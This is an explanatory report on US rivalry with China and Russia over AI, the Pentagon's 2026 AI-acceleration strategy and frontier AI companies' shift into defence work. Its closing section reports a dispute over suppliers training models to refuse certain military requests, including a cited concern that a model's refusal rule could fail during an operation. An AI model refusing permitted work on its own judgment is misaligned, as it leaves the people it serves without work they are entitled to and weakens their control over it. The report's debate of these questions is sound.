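# US rivalry with China and Russia over AI, and how it draws AI companies into defence work

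## How AI became a matter of rivalry between great powers

The governments of the United States, China and Russia all describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power. The US government treats AI development as a contest, mainly with China and less so with Russia. Since 2024 the leading American AI companies have taken on military work, which several of them used to bar, and some now supply their models for classified networks. Their customer is the US Department of Defense, often called the Pentagon. That is still the department's legal name, but it has also used the title Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

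### Frontier models and the companies that make them

US law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people have set. That definition would include a spam filter, but the rivalry is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most grew out of language models. A developer trains a very large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

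The same AI model can do civilian and military work if it is given different documents and instructions. A model that can read a long contract, list the risky clauses and draft a reply can also read intelligence reports, find where they disagree and draft a brief for a commander. In its 2021 *Final Report*, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called AI "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology", meaning that it serves both civilian and military ends.

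Commercial AI models do not yet suit every military use. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, said such models were still too slow and too large to run inside something like a drone. For now they are better suited to headquarters than to weapons. The researcher also saw "huge risks" in military use because Google had not trained or evaluated its models specifically for it.

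Private companies build the leading American AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. By contrast, the American government ran the wartime atomic bomb project, owned the result and was its only possible customer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and collects the differences that critics of the comparison raise. These critics point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that much of its research and development happens outside the state.

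Private companies probably play such a large role in AI in good part because it has so many uses. Unlike a warhead, a general-purpose model has paying customers in almost every industry, so investors will fund its training without waiting for government money. The cost keeps most others out. Schmidt and Work worried in the commission's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs, because the most advanced work needed ever more data and computing power. The commission wanted the US government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion a year by 2026, partly to give more researchers access to those resources.

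A state that buys a technology instead of building it has to deal with the seller's terms. Frontier AI companies publish usage restrictions, which limit what customers may do with their models. The Pentagon has pressed for an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of those restrictions. Nolan reported in May 2026 that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted such wording. Anthropic refused, and in response the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, an official finding that a supplier endangers national security, which allows the government to exclude its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

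### What it means to be ahead

"China is catching up" can be true in one sense and false in another. A country can lead in at least three things:

- **Model ability:** how well its best models perform.
- **Chips and compute:** how good its chips are, and how much compute it has. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI.
- **Military adoption:** how far its armed forces have put AI to use in their daily work, with the data, training and networks that this requires.

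These leads reinforce one another only loosely. More compute generally helps a developer train a better model, but ability can also spread without chips changing hands. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Others use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires part of the other's ability at lower cost. Export controls, the government limits on selling or sending technology abroad, directly affect a rival's supply of chips but only indirectly affect the quality of its models. An army benefits from a very capable model only once it uses it.

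The 2021 commission's findings show how much a country's position can differ across AI capability, chips and adoption. Schmidt and Work judged China "an AI peer in many areas" and a leader in some applications. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, but the United States no longer made the most advanced ones. Most of them came from a single plant separated from China by 110 miles of water. Schmidt and Work also thought the government was "a long way from being 'AI-ready'", which had little to do with what American laboratories could build.

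Hatz found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole because AI is not a specific weapon, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. The narrower terms "race dynamics" and "security dilemma" are more useful. Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors, including companies with no quarrel over security, to move faster and perhaps take more risk because others may get ahead. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rivals feel threatened, so they respond in kind, even if no state wants to attack.

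### From Beijing's plan to the 2021 commission

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition", according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 1 trillion in 2030.

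American readers could find plenty to worry them in the Chinese State Council's AI plan. The Council wanted a "first-mover advantage", called for research to pass freely between civilian and military users, and listed stronger national defence among its aims. But a large part of the text is about factories, hospitals, an ageing population and the running of cities. The Council also claimed a world lead in voice and image recognition, but conceded that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan shows that the government meant to lead in AI and knew it did not yet do so, but it is much weaker evidence of a programme aimed mainly at war.

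Six weeks later, on 1 September, President Vladimir Putin told Russian pupils at the start of the school year that "whoever becomes the leader" in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, a 2018 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

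People usually quote Putin's line about AI and ruling the world without what he said next. Meyer (2017) pointed out in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that Putin went on to say that it would be undesirable for anyone to win a monopoly, and that Russia would share its know-how if it came to lead. He was urging schoolchildren to study hard, and he thought their country was behind. In his opening remarks, reproduced in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he told them that some other countries had far larger populations and more effective technology. The line is some evidence of how important Moscow considered AI, but very little evidence of what Russia could do with it.

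That same month Google signed a contract with the Pentagon for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google worked on computer vision software, which detects and identifies objects in video, so that analysts need not watch every hour of it. Many staff objected when they learned of the work. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the 18-month contract would end in March 2019 with no follow-on.

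A week later, at the height of the protest, Google published a set of AI principles. It promised not to pursue technologies that cause or directly facilitate injury to people, but said it would continue working with militaries in other ways (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*).

Pentagon advisers saw the stakes differently from the protesters. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department on technology, had compared the importance of winning the race to adopt AI to that of "nuclear weapons in the 1940s", according to The Intercept (2018). Maven continued without Google. The data company Palantir supplies its successor, the Maven Smart System, which is now the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, as company policies loosened more widely. When its 2026 deal for classified work leaked, close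 to 600 employees signed a letter of protest, but the company went ahead with the deal.

Congress had meanwhile sought a strategy by creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a 2018 defence bill. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce picked the commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Its other members included Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon, two companies with cloud services to sell to the government. Some of the people who urged Washington to spend more on AI therefore worked for firms that stood to receive the money, though that is no reason to dismiss the commission's findings.

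The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence reported in March 2021 that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade, and that American forces could lose their technical advantage in the same period if they did not adopt AI faster. It said the military should be ready by 2025, and recommended tighter export controls on the equipment for making advanced chips. It thought a global ban on autonomous weapons was neither feasible nor in the American interest, but it wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and to set up talks with rivals on how AI might destabilise a crisis.

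### Dominance as policy, and the Pentagon's AI office

President Trump made leadership in AI the stated aim of federal policy within days of returning to office. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), dated 23 January, commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. The new order told officials to identify agency actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of dominance, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. It also gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, which Trump released that July. The order does not mention China or specify which kind of lead would count as dominance.

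The Pentagon office responsible for spreading AI has changed its name and rank several times. It began as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, when Google gave up Maven. Its early projects included predicting when equipment would need repair and helping with disaster relief. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office replaced it under a December 2021 memo and reported directly to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking official. In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the office down a level, under the department's research chief, which the Congressional Research Service called "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the centre, thought the move signalled to the forces that AI was not a priority, while its defenders said it would bring research and deployment closer together.

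On 13 November 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office, after a September order from Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. In the industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but the order gives the new term exactly the legal meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The new name therefore marks no technical advance, as Vincent (2026) also noted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

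When the Pentagon announced the office's new name, it said that existing programmes and partnerships would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's summary, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office supports the Maven Smart System and a department-wide data platform, and before the change it was also developing AI agents for office work. Its head, Cameron Stanley, has to carry out the policy of rapid adoption in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy.

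Four views of this rivalry compete. The prevailing view in Washington is that the side that adopts AI fastest will win. "Speed wins; speed dominates," the Pentagon's chief, Pete Hegseth, said in remarks that Air University published. Companies that take military work argue that democracies need the best models to defend themselves, and that responsible developers should supply them. Many AI safety researchers respond that the rush itself is the danger, because it pushes companies and governments to deploy systems they cannot yet control. Sceptics doubt that there is a single race with a finish line, and suspect that talk of one overstates the threat from China and Russia.

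## Washington's case for moving fastest

The US government's argument for speed is more about using AI than inventing it. Officials believe that American companies already build the best models, but they worry that China's armed forces could start using slightly worse ones sooner. The White House made the general case in July 2025, and the Pentagon turned it into orders with deadlines in January 2026.

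### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The three officials who signed it wrote that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They compared the contest to the space race, but that race had an obvious end, a landing on the Moon. The closest they came to describing victory in AI was a world in which allies build on American chips, models and applications.

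Most of the plan deals with regulation, data centres and exports. Its military argument starts from the claim that good AI tools are available but large, established American organisations are slow to adopt them. The Pentagon, with about three million military and civilian staff, is an extreme case. The White House told it to "aggressively adopt" AI, list the work that AI could take over, and make each successful switch permanent as quickly as practicable. The White House also wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far American and rival security services use AI.

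In a more cautious passage, the White House conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use "where lives are at stake". It proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to make models easier to understand and control. It presented this research as a way to use AI more widely in defence, and did not suggest delaying adoption until models were better understood.

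### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a six-page memo to the whole department. It was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The Biden administration's 2023 version had also called for rapid adoption of commercial frontier models, but Hegseth added much more specific projects and deadlines and bluntly ranked the risks.

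He began by claiming that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". He called this change a race, driven by the pace of commercial AI. He wrote that the United States already led its adversaries in bringing AI into its forces, but he gave no measurement of that lead. He said it also had more compute, better models, more inventive companies and deeper capital markets, as well as data from two decades of combat and intelligence operations.

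"Speed wins" is partly a claim about learning. A military that fields a tool early gets feedback early, and can field a better version while the enemy is still working out how to counter the first. Hegseth wanted that feedback "within days not years". He described adoption rates and cycle time (roughly how long each round of improvement takes) as "decisive variables" and ordered officials to measure them. Speed should also help in battle. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said AI tools could achieve "decision superiority", which means making better decisions, sooner, than the other side.

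Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" were to show the rest of the department how fast it could move:

- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI, and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.
- **Ender's Foundry** builds faster and better simulations of combat against enemies who also use AI.
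- **Open Arsenal** is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** concerns deterrence. Hegseth described it only as a move from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results".
- **GenAI.mil** gives the department's staff access to leading American models, at every level of classification.
- **Enterprise Agents** works out how to build and deploy agents for office work.

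Each project got a single leader, monthly reviews and six months to produce a first demonstration. Every service, regional command and defence agency then had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the same pattern. This forced copying is the cleverest part of the strategy. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* points out, the Pentagon's usual problem has been adopting inventions, and a brilliant pilot project doesn't solve that unless other units take it up.

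Hegseth also ordered that the forces receive the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. That is a very large change because officials must certify that software is secure enough before it can run on a military network, a step called an authority to operate. A single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), which also cites a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting one in under six months.

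To close the gap, Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly under the department's research chief and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. He listed rules on data sharing, security approval, testing, certification, contracting and hiring as likely obstacles, and said officials should weigh the trade-offs "as if we were at war". Supporters think such rules cause most of the delay. Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, wrote for the Hudson Institute that thousands of invisible internal rules were the main thing slowing the department. As a Pentagon supplier, Palantir has an interest in faster buying, but the authorisation times suggest that Sankar has a point.

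Hegseth wrote in the memo that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how far a system does what its makers and users intend, but in a large bureaucracy it can also mean agreement among offices. In either sense, he was telling staff to act before they had settled every problem. In the same memo, he ordered "any lawful use" clauses added to the Pentagon's AI contracts.

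### Why adoption may matter more than invention

The idea that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it predates the present rivalry over AI. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, traces it to two scholars. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that how fast a military adopts a new technology depends on its money and its ability to reorganise itself. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that states gain a transformative advantage from their ability to spread a technology, and that analysts give too much weight to who invented it.

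A country could lead in model ability and still fall behind in military adoption. Suppose an American company releases a model six months before a Chinese company releases its equal. If American forces take twelve months to field their model and Chinese forces take three, the Chinese forces will have theirs in use three months earlier.

| | Model released | Time to field it | In military use |
|---|---|---|---|
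| United States | Month 0 | 12 months | Month 12 |
| China | Month 6 | 3 months | Month 9 |

China fields its model first, at month nine, even though the model came out six months after the American one, because the United States takes nine months longer to adopt. If American forces met Hegseth's 30-day target, they would have their model at about month one, eight months before China. To get the same eight-month lead without faster adoption, American laboratories would have to be 17 months ahead of Chinese ones.

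A single three-month gap would matter only if a war broke out during it, but companies release new models all the time. If the same delays recurred with each generation, American troops would always be using models a year behind the best American ones. Chinese troops would be only nine months behind, and would have had longer to learn how to use each model.

The example assumes that both forces would use a model equally well once they had it, though nobody knows whether they would. Its point still seems right for any model lead that is short compared with the time armies need to absorb new equipment. Public estimates put the gap between American and Chinese models in months. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once a rival's models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects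 them to command systems.

Analysts who favour speed also think China's system is well suited to adopting military AI. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese state steers universities, laboratories and private firms towards the needs of the armed forces. The Foreign Policy Research Institute concluded that the United States cannot and should not copy this, and has to win by learning faster and replacing its tools more quickly.

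### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth has taken the argument furthest with drones. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of uncrewed and robotic systems across all the services. He said the lesson of Ukraine was that no single type of drone wins wars, and that a military needs "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants one organisation to both buy equipment and fight with it, so that engineers and front-line units can improve it together.

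The Pentagon hopes to establish the Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027 but first needs legislation from Congress. A four-star officer would lead it (Newsroom America, *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, 2026). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026). Combatant commands direct forces from several services in one region or for one function. Each service would also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command, led jointly by Owen West, who heads the Pentagon's unit for buying commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

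For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, Inside Government Contracts reported. With other spending on drones and defences against them, the total request came close to $74 billion. The Cipher Brief had complained that no budget followed the January strategy. If Congress grants the request, it would largely resolve that complaint for drones.

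Congress had been considering a similar command since at least June. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, congressional officials said that Ukraine and Russia had influenced the idea by creating separate forces for uncrewed systems in 2024 and 2025. In this respect, Washington is following a rival's example. The Senate Armed Services Committee preferred to allow a new command rather than require one, and officials had not decided whether it should be a combatant command.

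### What has to be true, and what defence analysts dispute

Moving fastest makes sense only if rivals will not slow down. The best evidence that they won't is China's stated ambition. In March 2026 US intelligence agencies judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030, the date set in China's 2017 plan. This is much weaker evidence of how China would respond to American restraint. Hegseth did not discuss in his memo whether American haste might cause China to hurry.

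The case also assumes that the speed of AI adoption decides wars, but the evidence from the 2026 war with Iran is mixed. AI made targeting faster. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, cites an intelligence official's estimate that the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before it used computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after the Maven system incorporated Claude, Anthropic's model. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Yet Steckler finds that this brought no strategic success, and compares it to Vietnam, where dropping a huge number of bombs did not bring victory either.

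Ukraine provides stronger evidence. Steckler reports a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and one Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each. However, human pilots still control the drones, and much of the benefit comes from making them cheaply in enormous numbers.

Steckler also gives what may be the strongest argument for urgency: a country that waits for war to reorganise its military may run out of time. A war for survival would remove most of the habits and rules that slow the military down, but it could not instantly produce new doctrine, retrained troops, or factories that make drones without Chinese parts. This is a good reason to start reorganising now, though a weaker one for fielding every new model within a month.

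The most doubtful premise is that the military can repair its mistakes. Hegseth wrote of "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning", which is sensible for office software, where someone can spot a bad summary and correct it. A mistake with a weapon can kill people before anyone corrects it. Kane and Chaudhry, the second of whom works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, cite the American Patriot air defence batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system and had no way to question it when its assumptions were wrong. The Patriot was also a mature system with one narrow job, unlike a newly released language model.

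Learning from failures also requires someone to notice and count them. In the most recent public test of Maven, in 2024, the system identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has no independent way to tell whether that gap has since closed. Running a test takes engineers, data and computers, which the Barrier Removal Board cannot supply, though it can waive the test.

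Other critics object to how the strategy treats oversight. *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the Pentagon has turned oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that officials will measure success by the rate of adoption and ignore reliability. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", though not of error. Defense One noted that he neither repeated nor withdrew the department's stated preference for meaningful human control of weapons, which leaves commanders to interpret it.

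Even some supporters of the strategy have practical worries. The Foreign Policy Research Institute warned that sharing data widely gives spies more to steal, that the 30-day rule could tie the Pentagon to a handful of suppliers, and that offices may not comply.

Hegseth's main reply is that critics overlook the drawbacks of caution. He said at SpaceX in January that the country could "no longer afford to wait a decade" for its traditional contractors to deliver "a perfect system" (The Washington Times, 2026). Officials can also point out that the board cannot waive laws, that the Action Plan requires military AI to be "secure and reliable", and that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists assurance among its aims. Kane and Chaudhry answer that the memorandum did not make any office responsible for assurance and provided no money for it.

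Few of these critics demand perfection. In *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, Dumbacher and Horowitz support taking more risk to buy faster. Steckler wants to keep testing but modernise it. Kane and Chaudhry would speed things up by making provisional security approval the default for AI models. They would still require a separate test of whether a model does what its seller promises before anyone uses it to choose targets, and the dispute is largely about this test.

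The strategy set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its seven projects. Kane and Chaudhry reported that, as of mid-August, the Pentagon had missed the deadline and made no statement on how the projects were going.

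## The companies' case for working with the military

Hegseth's 30-day rule only works if the companies that build frontier models are willing to supply them. At the start of 2024, several of those companies had rules against most military work. By February 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google had all loosened their rules. They first cited unclear wording and faster paperwork, and later the rivalry with China and the defence of democracy.

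### Thirteen months of policy changes

OpenAI was the first of the companies to relax its rules on military use. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". It then dropped the military ban without announcing it, and told users not to harm themselves or others, giving weapons as an example, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). A spokesperson said the company wanted clearer rules. OpenAI added, in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024), that it was already working with the Pentagon's advanced research agency on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old ban allowed this.

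The rule was clumsy, but OpenAI could have fixed it by adding an exception for cybersecurity instead of removing the whole phrase. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the company had replaced a clear prohibition with "flexibility and compliance with the law". Much of what armies do, including developing weapons, is lawful.

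Anthropic moved in smaller steps. In June 2024 it announced contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use its Claude models for foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or giving diplomats early warning of military action. It kept its restrictions on weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. It said AI could improve how "elected governments serve their constituents".

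That November Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. In their announcement, Anthropic and Palantir gave reasons that would apply to almost any business software: reading large amounts of data, spotting patterns, reviewing documents and helping officials decide quickly. A Palantir executive cited the example of an insurer that had cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

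Meta was much more direct about China. Its terms for Llama, its family of open-weight models, prohibited military and espionage uses, as Mobile World Live noted, but in November 2024 it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that China and other competitors were "racing to develop their own open source models". He thought one such model would probably become the world's standard, as the Linux operating system had, and he wanted it to be American. Oracle was already using Llama to help technicians repair aircraft, and Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses. In September 2025 Meta extended the offer to key allies. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Meta, 2025) also describes headsets and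 other wearable devices that Meta and Anduril, a defence technology company, were developing for soldiers.

OpenAI had its own partnership with Anduril by December 2024. The two planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone attacks, so that troops could detect and respond to drones faster. In their joint release, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies cited "the accelerating race between the United States and China". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned only democratic values and protecting American personnel in the release. But in a newspaper article that July, summarised by GZERO Media (2024), he had described a contest of the United States against China and Russia.

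Google followed in February 2025. It deleted a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which had covered weapons (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*), and dropped its pledge on surveillance. When reporters asked why, a spokesperson pointed them to a blog post that did not mention the old promises (Fortune, 2025). In that post, Google's *Responsible AI*, two executives wrote that, amid global competition, "democracies should lead in AI development". Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks, and would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

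| Date | Change | Main reason given | Names China? | Appeals to democracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its military ban | Clearer rules, cybersecurity work | No | No |
| June 2024 | Anthropic allows foreign intelligence analysis | Helping elected governments | No | Barely |
| November 2024 | Meta opens Llama to US defence users | American models should set the world standard | Yes | Yes |
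| November 2024 | Anthropic joins Palantir | Faster analysis | No | No |
| December 2024 | OpenAI joins Anduril | Defence against drones, keeping a lead | Yes | Yes |
| February 2025 | Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledges | Democracies should lead | No | Yes |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave rivalry with China as its reason for first relaxing its rules, though executives may have had it in mind all along. OpenAI adopted the language of democratic leadership in October 2024, nine months after it dropped the ban. It wrote that democracies should "continue to take the lead" (OpenAI, 2024), but still forbade anyone to use its models to harm people or develop weapons.

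Both companies have since gone much further. In July 2026 OpenAI published principles that do not rule out offensive operations or work on targeting. In October 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to let defence customers carry out cyber operations with Claude if a human stayed involved. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed cyber operations and operational planning among Claude's military uses (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026).

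### Why democracies should have it first

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives the fullest version of the argument that these companies share. The argument starts from the claim that nobody can stop powerful AI. Amodei thinks the method for building it is so simple that if one company declines, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian governments would carry on, and nobody has a way to make them stop.

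He then asks what an autocrat could do with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a huge number of AI systems that outperform human experts. Today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Armed drones and automated surveillance would remove that limit. A foreign country without comparable AI would be "outsmarted at every turn".

The usual defences might not work against powerful AI. Nuclear weapons deter invasion only if they would survive an attack, and powerful AI might locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Defensive drones and better cybersecurity would require AI about as good as the attacker's. Since each generation of AI can help build the next, whoever gets ahead may keep extending their lead. Amodei concludes that democracies must build powerful AI first and arm themselves with it, because "I simply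 don't think there is any other way." He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat, since China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.

Amodei wants to withhold chips from China to give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they can use to build AI more carefully. He values the lead partly because it would let them slow down a little, so his argument differs somewhat from Hegseth's case for speed.

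OpenAI also argues that governments cannot regulate what they do not understand. It says officials who use powerful models will be better able to supervise them and to defend against states that use AI without similar commitments to rights and law. OpenAI calls these states authoritarian and does not name China.

Meta's argument leads to almost the opposite policy from Amodei's. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, while Meta wants its models to spread as widely as possible. Openness makes sense if the aim is to influence the world's software, but rivals can also download an open-weight model and use it, whatever the licence forbids. The Chinese military had reportedly already done so with Llama when Meta opened it to the Pentagon, a sequence that Gizmodo treated with some mockery.

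The argument has two weaknesses that don't depend on any particular contract. Amodei asserts that there is no way to get autocracies to stop but does not examine what an agreement might look like. He is also reasoning about systems far more powerful than the Claude 3 models that Anthropic first offered for reviewing documents. A supporter could plausibly answer that armies need years of practice before such systems arrive, but that is a better reason for early familiarity with AI than for any specific military use.

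### Who should draw the line

All of these companies accept that democracies need AI for their defence. They disagree about what a company may refuse when its customer is an elected government.

OpenAI bases its position on legitimacy, arguing in its principles that neither unaccountable regimes nor "a small group of private actors" should decide how governments use AI. Where governments answer to their public and respect the rule of law, it says, hard choices about force and privacy "belong to them". Voters can remove a president but not company heads such as Altman or Amodei. Dees (2026), a retired US Army general, objects in *A retired general's warning* that the present system gives "a small number of unaccountable private firms effective veto power" over how the country uses AI.

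Armies also need to know what their tools will do. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe how a supplier can narrow a commander's options without giving any orders. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, change the model's behaviour through an update, or threaten to withdraw the model. Even without bad intentions, a supplier could write a rule that seems sensible for the public but fails badly during an operation, and the person who wrote it would not be answerable for the result.

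Google and OpenAI both accepted "any lawful use" terms, but OpenAI kept some limits. It opposes mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. Many of these limits depend on the government's own rules. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when the two sides signed, even if officials later relax them.

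Amodei agrees that the military, not its suppliers, should make military decisions. In his February 2026 statement, he wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He refused only two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. A week later, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described these refusals as limits on broad areas of use that gave the company no say in operations.

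The case for refusing to supply AI for autonomous weapons is mostly about engineering. Amodei thinks democracies may eventually need such weapons, but that current models are too unreliable to run them. A manufacturer that knows how its product fails has good reason to refuse a use that could kill the customer's own soldiers, and it may know more about those failures than the officials buying the product.

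Amodei complains that surveillance law is out of date. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. That mattered less when nobody had time to piece the records together, but AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone. A practice may be legal only because legislators never expected it to become feasible. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* makes the related point that past governments stretched the idea of "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programmes.

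Amodei's essay argues that democracies have partly relied on repression needing many people, some of whom will refuse to take part, and that AI lets a handful of people do the same work. If fewer soldiers and officials are in a position to refuse, it matters more that suppliers can. This seems to be the best argument for letting an unelected company say no, though it supports refusing tools of repression much more clearly than refusing weapons for use abroad.

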